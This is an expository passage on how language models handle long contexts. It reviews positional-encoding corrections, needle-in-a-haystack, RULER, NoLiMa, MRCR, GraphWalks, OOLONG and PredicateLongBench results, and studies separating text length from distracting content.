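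Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tested the encoding explanation. They divided all of a model's position numbers by a fixed ratio. With a ratio of 2, a token 1,000 places back is encoded as if it were 500 places back. If RoPE's weakening of distant links causes recency, ratios below 1 should strengthen the advantage of the end and ratios above 1 should reduce it. These are their results, in percent correct, for the model Vicuna-7B with ten passages:

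| Ratio | Answer at the start | In the middle | At the end | End minus start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 56.0 | 51.0 | 68.0 | +12.0 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 64.0 | 57.4 | 64.8 | +0.8 |
| 1.5 | 65.2 | 60.0 | 64.0 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 61.5 | 59.0 | 62.5 | +1.0 |
| 2.5 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 57.0 | −2.5 |

Stretching the distances clearly strengthened recency, as the explanation predicts. The differences in the last column for the other ratios are small enough to be chance. The middle remained the worst position at every ratio up to 2, so RoPE's distance effect is probably not the only cause of the dip. At a ratio of 2.5, accuracy fell at both ends, perhaps because the compressed positions include fractions that the model never saw in training.

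Zhang and colleagues also noticed that some heads followed the relevant passage wherever it stood, while others attended only to the beginning and end. Their method, multi-scale positional encoding (Ms-PoE), therefore gives each head its own ratio between 1.2 and 1.8 and makes the smallest changes to heads that already work well. This raised accuracy for passages in the middle from 57.4% to 63.0% and reduced the gap between the best and worst positions from 7.4 points to 4.2. On a lookup task with 50 pairs of strings, average accuracy rose from 36% to 80%. On a set of summarising and question-answering tasks, the six models tested gained between 0.6 and 3.8 points on average.

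Herasimchyk and colleagues later tested their newer theory in a similar way, by strengthening or weakening the attention part of each layer relative to its residual connection. The theory correctly predicted the direction in which primacy and recency changed in all 24 comparisons. Others have tried to counter dilution, for example by adjusting attention scores to the length of the text, as Chiang and Cholak did earlier. Liu lists 13 methods for keeping attention sharp over long distances.

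All these corrections require access to the model's internals, so a questioner using a commercial chat system cannot apply them. The developer may already have built in something similar, or trained the model on examples that flatten the curve, as the *LongCrafter* data did.

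## What do needle-in-a-haystack and RULER-style tests show?

Questioners who cannot inspect a commercial model's internals can look up its scores on long-context tests. These tests hide information in a long text and measure how often a model recovers or uses it. The easiest ones no longer separate strong models from weak ones, but accuracy on harder ones still falls as the text gets longer. The planet interrogation requires a model to apply an early condition that the question never mentions, and none of these tests requires quite that.

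### One sentence in a long text

In 2023 the developer Gregory Kamradt published a test called "needle in a haystack". He took a collection of essays by the investor Paul Graham (the haystack) and inserted a sentence (the needle) stating that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. He then asked GPT-4 Turbo for the best thing to do in San Francisco, told it to use only the text provided, and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

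Kamradt repeated this test at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and at 15 depths, from the start of the text to its end. The results form a grid with length on one axis and depth on the other. GPT-4 Turbo began to miss the sentence in texts longer than 73,000 tokens, mainly when it was between 7% and 50% of the way through the text.

As the transcript of an interrogation grows, the position of an early statement on this grid changes. With the turn lengths assumed earlier, the stipulation about the planet's tilt begins 64% of the way into a context of 1,440 tokens at turn 4. By turn 10 it begins 22% of the way into 4,200 tokens, and by turn 40 it begins 5% of the way into 18,000. GPT-4 Turbo found the needle reliably at all of these lengths, so on this evidence even a model from 2023 should keep the stipulation for forty turns.

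Needle-in-a-haystack results can give too optimistic a picture because the test is easy. The question repeats the needle's own words, and a sentence about sandwiches stands out among essays on startups. In 2024, Yen and colleagues found that almost all the leading models they tested got the top score at 128,000 tokens. Chroma, a database company that has built harder variants of the test, also describes the original as simple retrieval of a known sentence.

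Needle scores are also a poor guide to how well a model does practical tasks. Hugging Face's *Introducing HELMET* finds little correlation between needle scores and performance on tasks such as summarising or writing with citations. Scores on more complex artificial tasks correlated better. A model that fails the needle test is unlikely to cope with a long interrogation, but one that passes may not cope either.

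### RULER and effective context length

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA created *RULER* (2024) to test more than search. Its 13 tasks fall into four groups:

| Group | Number of tasks | What the model has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrieval | 8 | Find one or more needles, sometimes among many of the same form |
| Multi-hop tracing | 1 | Follow a chain of variable assignments |
| Aggregation | 2 | Name the most frequent words in a long list |
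| Question answering | 2 | Answer a question from passages mixed with irrelevant ones |

In a typical retrieval task, the text assigns a "magic number" to each of several words and the model has to give the number for one of them. In the tracing task, the text might set X1 to 97498, later set X2 equal to X1, and later still set X3 equal to X2. The model then has to name every variable with the value 97498. A program generates all the items, so a tester can make them any length.

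RULER's creators used the results to define a model's effective context length:

effective context length = the longest input at which average score ≥ threshold.

RULER set the threshold for effective context length at 85.6%, the score of a small model, Llama-2-7B, at its full window of 4,000 tokens. All the models tested had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half still met the threshold at that length. GPT-4, with an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, scored 96.6% at 4,000, 87.0% at 64,000 and 81.2% at 128,000, so its effective context length was 64,000.

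Eight of RULER's 13 tasks are needle tasks, though, so a high average can hide poor scores on the other five. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (Sandlund, 2026) reports scores by task for a small model trained to split a long document into pieces and hand them to copies of itself. At 320,000 tokens, this system found every needle but scored only 0.64 on tracing variables and 0.18 on naming common words. Its average was still 0.858, just above RULER's threshold, so its effective context length would be at least 320,000 tokens by the original definition.

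The low score on common words came from how this system combined its partial lists, so an ordinary model may have different weaknesses. But for any model, perfect scores on the 8 needle tasks, out of 13 tasks in total, contribute 62 points out of 100 to the average. For an interrogation, the results for tracing and question answering are more useful than the average.

### Questions that share no words with the answer

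*NoLiMa* (2025) removes the most obvious clue in a needle test, the wording shared by the question and the needle. In one item, the needle is a sentence saying that a character named Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Searching for "Dresden" finds nothing, so the model has to use its knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden.

Of 13 models with advertised windows of at least 128,000 tokens, 11 scored less than half as well on 32,000-token texts as on short ones. GPT-4o was one of the exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3% on short texts to 81.6% at 16,000 tokens and 69.7% at 32,000.

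The dilution formula from the previous section suggests why the decline starts so early. A needle that shares no words with the question probably matches the model's query less well, so its lead over the other tokens is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that the lead falls from 10 to 7. The needle's share of attention then falls from 0.96 to 0.52 among 1,000 other tokens, and from 0.55 to about 0.06 among 18,000. The same loss of lead cuts the share by about half in the shorter text and by about 90% in the longer one.

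The planet question is of this type. "When does summer fall in each hemisphere?" shares no important word with "the planet has no axial tilt", and the model needs some astronomy to connect them. At 18,000 tokens, the transcript is also slightly longer than the texts on which GPT-4o scored 81.6%. A newer model that reasons before answering may do better, because it could first write that seasons depend on axial tilt and then search the transcript for "axial tilt".

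NoLiMa also defines effective context length differently, as the longest context at which a model keeps at least 85% of its own score on short texts. By this measure, GPT-4o's effective context length was only 8,000 tokens.

### One of several matching answers

The test closest to an interrogation is Multi-Round Co-reference Resolution (MRCR), which Google introduced with its Gemini 1.5 models in 2024. OpenAI later published an open version. The context is a long artificial conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, and some of the requests are identical.

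Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, give a sample item. The user asks for a scene in a play about readings, a riddle about cars, another riddle about cars, a formal letter about erasers and so on. The final request is for the sixth riddle about cars, with a random string of characters in front of it. An answer without that string gets 0. Otherwise a program compares the answer with the correct riddle:

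similarity = 2 × matching characters / (characters in the answer + characters in the correct riddle).

MRCR resembles an interrogation in that the text is a conversation, the needed passage is one of the assistant's earlier answers, and the other riddles match the topic just as well. A model must do a similar search when an interrogator says, "At turn 12 you told me that the planet's year has one hot season."

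MRCR also tests counting. To find the sixth riddle, the model has to recognise all six in order. If it had an independent 95% chance of noticing each one, it would count correctly only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). It could therefore choose the wrong riddle even if it could repeat every one of them when given the opening line. The same difficulty arises in an interrogation when a questioner refers to "turn 12" instead of quoting the earlier statement, because transcripts don't normally number their turns.

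Mai and Attia ran OpenAI's version on 11 models in 2025, with inputs of up to 128,000 words. Palmyra X5 scored highest, at 0.256. A wrong riddle can earn some credit for matching characters, so this score is not the share of riddles the model got right. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214, although it correctly answered 97% of multiple-choice questions about novels of similar length.

Part of that contrast may arise because models already know the novels. The main characters' names were replaced, but one sample passage still mentions the company InGen and its genetic engineering, from which a model could easily recognise *Jurassic Park*. Memory helps much less with MRCR's riddles and letters.

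MRCR scores have since risen a lot, but not steadily. On a later version of the test, at a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% and the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. The blogger thezvi noted in *Opus 4.7 Part 2* that Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only 59.2% at 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9%. Scores from different companies are even harder to compare, because Mai and Attia found that developers had reported results on different versions of MRCR, one of which outsiders could not use.

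### Following links and counting

GraphWalks tests whether a model can use one thing it has found to look for the next. OpenAI introduced it in 2025 with the models announced in *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*. The context is a long list of one-way links between points with meaningless names. A tiny version would be

a → b, a → c, b → d, c → d, c → e.

In the "parents" task, the model must list every point that links to a given point. The parents of d are b and c. In the breadth-first search task, the model starts at one point and must list the points it can reach in a certain number of steps. Starting at point a, it can reach d and e in two steps.

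Finding parents is mainly a search, because the name of the given point appears in every line that matters. In a breadth-first search, the model learns only from the first set of links what it has to look for next, and an early mistake carries over. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives the following scores, on a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | Search, 256,000 tokens | Search, 1 million | Parents, 256,000 | Parents, 1 million |
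| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Mythos 5 made almost no mistakes in finding parents at 256,000 tokens. In four of five runs, it missed only one point in one problem. Its breadth-first search was still clearly worse at a million tokens than at 256,000.

The comparison with GPT-5.5 is less certain, because Anthropic took that model's scores from OpenAI and changed the scoring for its own. Like the scores for detecting topic changes, these are F1 values. Anthropic gives full credit for an empty answer when the correct answer is empty, while the published method gives none. It also clarified that the model should list points exactly N steps away, rather than every point within N steps. In the tiny example, a model that misread the instruction and listed b,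 c, d and e would have two hits and two false alarms, for an F1 of 0.67. Outsiders can't rerun the longest items through Anthropic's public service, because they exceed its limit of a million tokens.

OOLONG (2025) goes further and makes almost every part of the text relevant. In its synthetic version, the model has to classify many short items and answer questions about the whole collection that no single item can answer. With a long list of dated text messages, a question might be how many are spam, which user sent the most spam, or whether spam became more common after a certain date.

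Sandlund tested GPT-5.4 on RULER and OOLONG at the same six lengths:

| Tokens | RULER | OOLONG |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 0.954 | 0.718 |
| 20,000 | 0.938 | 0.666 |
| 40,000 | 0.954 | 0.600 |
| 80,000 | 0.954 | 0.539 |
| 160,000 | 0.929 | 0.556 |
| 320,000 | 0.954 | 0.479 |

By NoLiMa's standard, a model's effective context length is the longest at which it keeps at least 85% of its baseline score. If the baseline for these results is the score at 10,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 has an effective context length of at least 320,000 tokens on RULER. On OOLONG its baseline is 0.718, so it must score at least 0.610, which it does at 20,000 tokens but not at 40,000. The two lengths differ by a factor of at least 16, so an effective context length means little unless the test is named.

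The exact cut-off on OOLONG is uncertain because Sandlund used 30 questions at each length, so chance could easily move a score by nine points. The overall decline is more convincing than the drop from any one length to the next.

Sandlund's small model, which reads at most 8,000 tokens at a time, scored 0.470 on OOLONG at 320,000 tokens, almost the same as GPT-5.4. This suggests that much of GPT-5.4's loss comes from handling so many items at once. However, the small model had the advantage of being trained on similar tasks.

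### Near misses

Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, tested how well models can tell the right answer from others that nearly qualify. In PredicateLongBench's main task, the model receives a list of about 26,000 made-up words, or 128,000 tokens, and has to find five neighbouring words in alphabetical order. With ordinary words, part of the list might read

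stone, apple, brick, cloud, daisy, eagle, birch.

The answer is "apple, brick, cloud, daisy, eagle". A decoy is a run such as "apple, cloud, brick, daisy, eagle", in which two words have changed places. Jain and Velingker added eight decoys, either scattered through the list or clustered around the correct run. They also did this with words from real documents. These are the percentages correct for three models with reasoning set to high:

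| Words | Model | No decoys | Scattered decoys | Clustered decoys |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Made up | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 1 | 98 |
| Made up | GPT-5.4 | 62 | 0 | 70 |
| Made up | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 2 | 64 |
| Real documents | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 | 49 | 93 |
| Real documents | GPT-5.4 | 36 | 36 | 68 |
| Real documents | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 11 | 56 |

In the made-up lists, eight scattered decoys were enough to bring every model's score close to zero. Eight decoys placed next to the answer did no harm, perhaps because the unusual cluster made the answer easier to locate. The lists were equally long, so length cannot explain the difference.

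Jain and Velingker conclude that accuracy falls across the board as they make the task harder. Their results for real documents are milder. There, scattered decoys lowered Opus 4.6's score by 12 points, had no effect on GPT-5.4, and slightly raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score. A conversation is more like a document than a list of random strings, so the near-zero scores on such lists probably exaggerate the danger to an interrogation.

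They also reflect a limit on how much the models could write. Jain and Velingker allowed 16,000 output tokens, and most failures happened because a model used them all. With 128,000, GPT-5.4's score without decoys rose from 62% to 92%. More output also raised scores in the harder versions, but they remained lower. In a chat, a model that runs out of tokens usually leaves its answer unfinished, which is easy to distinguish from a confident statement that summer runs from June to August.

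In another experiment, they asked models to find five neighbouring words that each contained a given string of letters, and in a separate version, to find all such runs. Every list had only one such run, so the correct answer was the same in both versions. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59% when it was asked for all runs, and from 91% to 20% with its reasoning set to low. GPT-5.4's score hardly changed. For some models, then, a follow-up question like "What did we agree about the planet's axis?" may be much easier than "Does anything we have agreed conflict with your answer?", which requires checking the entire transcript.

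Accuracy also depended on the number of items to check. When Jain and Velingker used shorter words, the 128,000-token list held 60,000 words instead of 26,000, and GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 92% to 10%, even with the larger output limit. A transcript with many brief, separate claims may therefore be harder to search than an equally long one with a few extended explanations.

### Scores for the newest models

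RULER is now of little use for comparing the best models. Sandlund calls it largely saturated for them, and GPT-5.4's flat results are consistent with this. The models in the tables above still have room to improve on GraphWalks, OOLONG and PredicateLongBench.

Developers have also changed what they report. The long-context section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, includes only ProgramBench, not GraphWalks or MRCR. ProgramBench gives a model a finished program and its documentation, and the model has to write code that behaves the same way. The work can fill a million-token window. Anthropic values the test because it is close to practical use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, also includes only ProgramBench in that section, with scores of 87.6% for Fable 5.1, 86.3% for Fable 5 and 85.4% for Opus 5.

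These results are impressive but hard to apply to an interrogation. A programming model can run its code, see that something is wrong and reread the documentation, while a model answering a question about summer gets no such warning. A failed ProgramBench test also does not show whether the model forgot a requirement or wrote a faulty function.

Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are newer than all of these models. They may well do better on the older tests, but MRCR scores fell from one Claude Opus model to the next, which is a good reason not to assume so.

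Long-context scores also partly measure general ability. Mai and Attia compared their ranking with one based on ordinary, shorter tests and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order. A model may therefore rank high on a long-context leaderboard because it is better at most things, not because its performance drops less as the text grows. Its decline from short to long texts on a single test is more informative about how it handles length than its rank is.

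### What a pass leaves untested

Mai and Attia acknowledge that their leaderboard includes no realistic conversations with users. People rarely repeat their earlier words in conversation. By turn 40 the questioner may call the stipulation "our assumption about the axis" or "what I said at the start", or may just refer to "this planet". NoLiMa tests whether a model can connect two different wordings, but each of its needles is a complete fact and each question states what to find. MRCR repeats its requests word for word. A model could do well on both and still misunderstand which of several assumptions "that" refers to.

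These tests also don't check whether a model can handle revised statements. Suppose the questioner decides at turn 25 to give the planet a tilt of 10 degrees after all. The transcript now contains two statements about the tilt, and the model has to use the later one. In RULER's tracing task, variables pass on a value but never change it. MRCR contains several versions of the same thing, but the final request specifies which one to return. The interrogation's question about summer doesn't indicate that there are two versions or that one has replaced the other.

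The tests also require little inference from what the model finds. For one question in the harder of two RULER tasks that Mai and Attia used, the model must find the address of the pub that the television character Mick Carter runs. One passage identifies the pub as the Queen Victoria, and another gives its address as 46 Albert Square. All 11 models scored 14 to 30 percentage points lower on such questions than on questions with the answer in a single passage. Some of that gap might remain in a short text, but the leaderboard has no short version for comparison. Joining two stated facts is still simpler than working out the seasons of an imaginary planet, which requires both the stipulation and knowledge that is not in the transcript.

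Finally, most of these tests use information that doesn't conflict with anything the model has learned, such as a magic number or the sixth riddle about cars. If the model misses that passage, it has no ready answer to give instead, whereas a model that misses the stipulation about the planet can give the standard answer for Earth.

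## Is it length that lowers accuracy, or what fills it?

Between turn 4 and turn 40, the planet transcript grows from 1,440 tokens to 18,000 and fills up with remarks about seasons, orbits and the Earth. If the model then gets the question about summer wrong, either change could be the cause. Length itself may make a model less accurate, whatever the added text is about, in which case the questioner should keep interrogations short. Or added text may lower accuracy only when the model could confuse it with the stipulation, in which case avoiding such remarks matters more than keeping the transcript short.

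Researchers have tried to separate the effects of length and content by keeping one fixed while changing the other, but they disagree about the result, in large part because they use different tasks. When a model only has to look something up, statements that compete with the correct answer cause most of the loss in accuracy. When it has to reason, unrelated text can also lower its accuracy, though the evidence for this is weaker for the strongest models.

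### Longer texts around the same question

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depended on two sentences. In one, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie, and the model has to say whether Samantha is younger than Julian. They then padded the text to as much as 3,000 tokens, a length the planet transcript reaches during turn 7. Average accuracy across five models, including GPT-4, fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

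Accuracy fell even when the padding was copies of the two needed paragraphs, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost less accuracy than they did with irrelevant text. Excerpts from books usually lowered accuracy more than paragraphs from other questions of the same type, the opposite of what Levy and colleagues had expected. On longer inputs, some models more often replied that they lacked information, so some of the decline had little to do with faulty reasoning.

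Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) found a similar decline in 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and its title has become a common name for the effect. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out the relevant parts of a large collection so a model doesn't have to read all of it. The company benefits if people believe that models are unreliable on long inputs, but it has published the study's code so others can check the results.

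In one experiment, Chroma asked models what writing advice the narrator got from a college classmate. Chroma wrote eight versions of the answer, some worded much like the question and others less so, and hid them in long texts that contained no other answer. Accuracy fell faster with length when the answer's wording was less similar to the question's. The position of the answer made no notable difference.

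Chroma also added near misses, such as advice from a college professor, or advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. Adding one lowered accuracy, adding four lowered it further, and the drop grew with length. Claude models often responded that they could find no answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong one. A questioner could easily take the first response for caution and the second for ignorance, though the same difficulty caused both.

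Length also doesn't easily explain why all 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text, since shuffling left the amount of text unchanged.

The experiment closest to an interrogation used 306 questions about long chat histories. Each model answered once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Models from all four families did better with the short version. Given a full history, Claude Sonnet 4 said the dates of a gardening workshop and a tomato planting were missing, though the history contained both. The comparison doesn't show whether length or irrelevant content caused the difference, because the full histories were longer and also contained passages that merely looked relevant.

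### Wrong answers from evidence the model can recite

A model might do worse on long inputs only because it can't find what it needs. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to rule this out. They took short problems in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming, split each into evidence and a question, and put up to 30,000 tokens of Paul Graham's essays between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to copy the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation as a failure.

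On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, Llama-3.1-8B copied 97% of the items perfectly both without the essays and with 30,000 tokens of them, but its accuracy fell from 63.2% to 39.0% when they were added. On a task that required adding up three variables from a list of 50, copying did get worse, with perfect copies falling from 100% to 83%, but accuracy fell much further, from 96% to 11%.

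These are use failures as defined earlier, in which the model can repeat the statement but doesn't apply it. In an example from the paper, x1 is 100, x2 equals x1, and x3 is x2 + 46. With 25,000 spaces inserted before the question, the model wrote that x2 equals 100 and then that it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2.

Perfect copying shows only that a model can retrieve a passage when asked. The model may still not have retrieved it while solving the problem.

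Du and colleagues then made the filler less distracting. They first replaced the essays with spaces, then moved the spaces in front of the evidence so that the evidence stood next to the question. They also tried masking the filler, which hides it from the model's attention without bringing the evidence closer to the question. The table shows the percentage points of accuracy lost at 30,000 tokens of filler. The last column averages the losses of both open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, over all four tasks.

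| Filler | Llama on MMLU | Mistral on MMLU | Average, all tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Essays between evidence and question | 24.2 | 20.3 | 41 |
| Spaces between evidence and question | 20.2 | 14.0 | 24 |
| Spaces before both | 19.4 | 10.1 | 14 |
| Masked filler between evidence and question | 21.1 | 11.8 | 26 |

With the filler masked, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 points on every task. Du and colleagues concluded that length alone lowers accuracy, even with nothing to distract the model.

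Their own results also show that content matters, since essays lowered accuracy more than spaces did in all eight combinations of model and task. Distance seems to matter too, since moving the evidence next to the question cut the average loss from 24 points to 14. The remaining 14 points, about a third of the loss with essays, are the best candidate for an effect of length itself.

Larger models lost much less accuracy. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added up the variables perfectly, but lost 1 point on MMLU and 7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. The paper also reports results for a Claude model, but those figures are unreliable because the text and table give different versions of the model and two of the four rows are identical.

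Du and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model first copies the relevant passages from the long text, then answers from a new prompt that contains only those passages and the question. With about 26,000 tokens of essays, the remedy raised Mistral's score on GSM8K from 35.5% to 66.7%. It also raised the score without any filler, from 70.6% to 76.2%, so shortening the text may not account for the whole gain. Still, Mistral could solve many of the problems it had got wrong in the long text.

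Recite-then-solve raised GPT-4o's scores on question-answering tasks from RULER by up to 4 points. It lowered the smaller models' scores on those tasks because they often copied the wrong passages. The method can help a model use evidence, but only if the model finds that evidence first.

### Neutral filler and rival statements

In 2026 Liu argued that competing information greatly lowers retrieval accuracy, while length has almost no effect. Each test text contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about the river's code. Liu changed the filler while keeping the text's length and the statement's position fixed. Neutral filler was random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence. Competing filler gave codes for nouns drawn at random from a list of 51, so some of it gave other codes for the river.

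At every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B was 96% to 100% accurate with neutral filler and 11% to 21% accurate with competing filler.

Liu also measured how much each filler lowered the probability that the model gave to the correct code:

loss = ln(probability in the short text / probability in the long text).

A loss of zero means the filler did no harm. At 32,000 tokens, the median loss was 0.004 with visible random numbers, 1.20 with the same numbers masked, and 4.76 with competing statements. The correct code therefore kept 99.6%, 30% and 0.9% of its original probability, respectively.

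However, the test with competing statements is partly unfair. At 32,000 tokens, a text gave the river about 50 other codes on average, and nothing marked 4821 as the right one. Picking one of the 51 codes at random would be correct 2% of the time, so 11% accuracy is above chance. The results show that competing statements split a model's answers, but not that the model missed information that would have identified the right one. A real transcript usually contains such information, for example that the questioner set the tilt for the invented planet and the model mentioned 23 degrees in a remark about Earth.

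In texts of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models were 97% to 100% accurate if only one statement gave a code for the river, even when the text was full of codes for other things. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 52% when at least one other statement also gave a code for the river.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average loss with exactly one rival was 1.37. Splitting the probability evenly between the two codes would give a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. A model that put 93% on one code and 7% on the other, and favoured the right one half the time, would have an average loss of 1.37. So the model may often put most of the probability on one of the two codes, which would make its mistakes look confident.

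Liu then compared two predictors of the loss across 126,473 trials: the share of attention left on the needed statement, measured in the eight heads that attended to it most in the short text, and the logarithm of the text's length. Depending on the model, attention share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, and length explained 2% to 8%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stayed near zero until the statement's share of attention fell to about 0.35, and then rose steeply. This suggests that attention can be diluted a good deal before a model starts to make mistakes.

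The comparison was a weak test of the effect of length, because these texts ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention was still the better predictor between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, but by a smaller margin. Attention explained 32% and length 2% in that range, compared with 58% and 5% in the short texts. Liu measured attention without changing it, so these figures alone don't establish that lost attention caused the errors. Hsieh and colleagues' corrections redirected attention and raised accuracy, which makes that explanation more plausible.

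The main limitation is that all the retrieval results come from models with at most 3 billion parameters and from one artificial lookup task, which requires no reasoning about the code once the model has found it.

### Why masking is a poor test of length

Masked filler seems ideal for isolating the effect of length because the model can't attend to it. Liu reproduced the drop in accuracy that Du and colleagues had reported. With 30,000 masked tokens, two models of 3 and 7 billion parameters lost 11 to 18 points on MMLU.

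But masking also leaves a gap in the position numbering. If the evidence occupies positions 1 to 50 and 30,000 masked tokens follow it, the model processes a short text whose numbering jumps from 50 to 30,051. Such a gap would explain why masking neutral filler hurt performance in the river task when leaving it visible did not.

Spaces are not a neutral filler either. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B MMLU questions with about 4,000 tokens of different fillers:

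| Filler | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The same text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the spaces removed about two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing. Long runs of spaces are probably rare in training texts, which may be why they lower accuracy more than prose does.

Both fillers meant to remove distraction are therefore unusual inputs, so losses with them are weak evidence about long conversations. The results with essays are stronger evidence. Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond about 4,000 tokens, but Du and colleagues in effect did, since the essays were ordinary prose unrelated to the questions. Llama-3.1-8B lost 24 points with 30,000 tokens of essays, so length can apparently lower a small model's accuracy on a question that requires reasoning, even if it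 doesn't affect lookup.

### Different content at the same length

*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues, 2026) kept the length fixed and changed what filled the text. Each test used 300 records totaling about 20,000 tokens, slightly more than the planet transcript. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 found the right record every time when the others were unrelated. When all the records had the same format but described different people or things, Claude's accuracy fell to 88.9% and GPT-4.1's to 96.7%. Only Claude's decline was statistically significant.

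Entries that shared a surname with the right entry lowered accuracy much less than entries that shared its format. Ghaffari and colleagues suggest that this is because the first name still distinguished the records. In an interrogation, many answers built on the same sentence pattern might likewise be easier to mix up than answers that only mention similar things.

A test at Meta of two small models found a more modest role for competition. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave each model a passage with the answer and 19 others that a search program had ranked as highly relevant. This cut the share of exactly correct answers from 52.5% to 24.5% for Phi-2 and from 51.5% to 22.0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Replacing 15 of the 19 with less relevant passages of the same length recovered only 6 of the 28 percentage points Phi-2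 had lost and 4.5 of the 29.5 Qwen had lost. Qwen's gain could be due to chance.

Four strong competitors were still in the text, so length may not have caused most of the loss. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) found in *The First Drop of Ink* that the first few strong competitors cause most of the loss in accuracy. They varied the share of strong competitors in texts of fixed length, up to 128,000 tokens. In one comparison, the first 10% of competitors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss, compared with the 10% expected if every competitor did equal harm.

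The attention formula explains this pattern. In the heads of Llama-3.1-8B that find information, a token from a strong competitor received on average about 340 times as much attention as a token of repeated filler. If a tenth of the added text is strong competition, that tenth receives about 97% of the attention that goes to added text, so further competitors can't change much. In the planet transcript, a tenth is 1,800 tokens, or about four turns on Earth's seasons.

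Gao and colleagues also found signs that length itself lowers accuracy. They shortened texts of 131,000 tokens step by step, removing only strong competitors from some and only random Wikipedia passages from others. Down to 47,000 tokens, accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. Removing competitors had a clear advantage only when almost none were left. Removing only random passages left all the strong competitors, about 26,000 tokens, in the text. If random passages attract little attention, removing them should hardly have helped unless length itself matters. But they may attract more attention than repeated filler does, so this evidence is only suggestive.

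### Unrelated text and reasoning

Models that reason before they answer show more directly how unrelated text could impair reasoning. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put passages from Shakespeare's plays in front of difficult mathematics and science problems. Each problem stayed complete and in one place, so the models had little to search for.

All five models wrote less hidden reasoning when Shakespeare came first. On the mathematics problems, Qwen3.5-27B cut its reasoning from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. On the science questions, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 78.3% to 57.6%, while Gemini 3 Flash's stayed at 89.6%. In the two models examined more closely, accuracy fell mainly on the medium and hard problems.

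The plays did not seem to confuse the models, which either didn't mention them or called them irrelevant and moved on. The models took almost as long as before to reach a first answer, but did much less checking afterwards. To test whether the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues took almost finished reasoning, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model write them again. The model ended its reasoning within those 64 tokens 21% of the time without filler, and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare in front of the same reasoning.

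Late in an interrogation, a model may therefore retrieve the stipulation and reason from it, but stop before noticing a mistake that it would have caught in a short conversation. A prompt demanding maximum effort lengthened gpt-oss-120b's reasoning by 14%, but the reasoning was still only half as long with Shakespeare in the context as without it.

It is less clear how much text this takes. Inserting a few hundred tokens shortened Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning on easier mathematics problems by 18%, and longer insertions shortened it by half. In *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026), however, 50 tokens of irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's score about as much as 300 did, the longest insertion tested. Some of the harm may arise as soon as anything irrelevant appears. If so, it would be present from the first few turns of an interrogation.

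Stronger models seem better protected against irrelevant text, though not against every kind. In *Distractor-Aware Truncation*, Arjmandi (2026) tested models on BABILong, which scatters short facts about people, objects and rooms through the text of books. Cutting the text to a quarter of its length while keeping every fact raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 20% to 28% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 33% to 43%. It made no real difference to Claude Opus 4.7, at about 73%, or to GPT-5.5, at about 94%. The texts had at most about 32,000 tokens.

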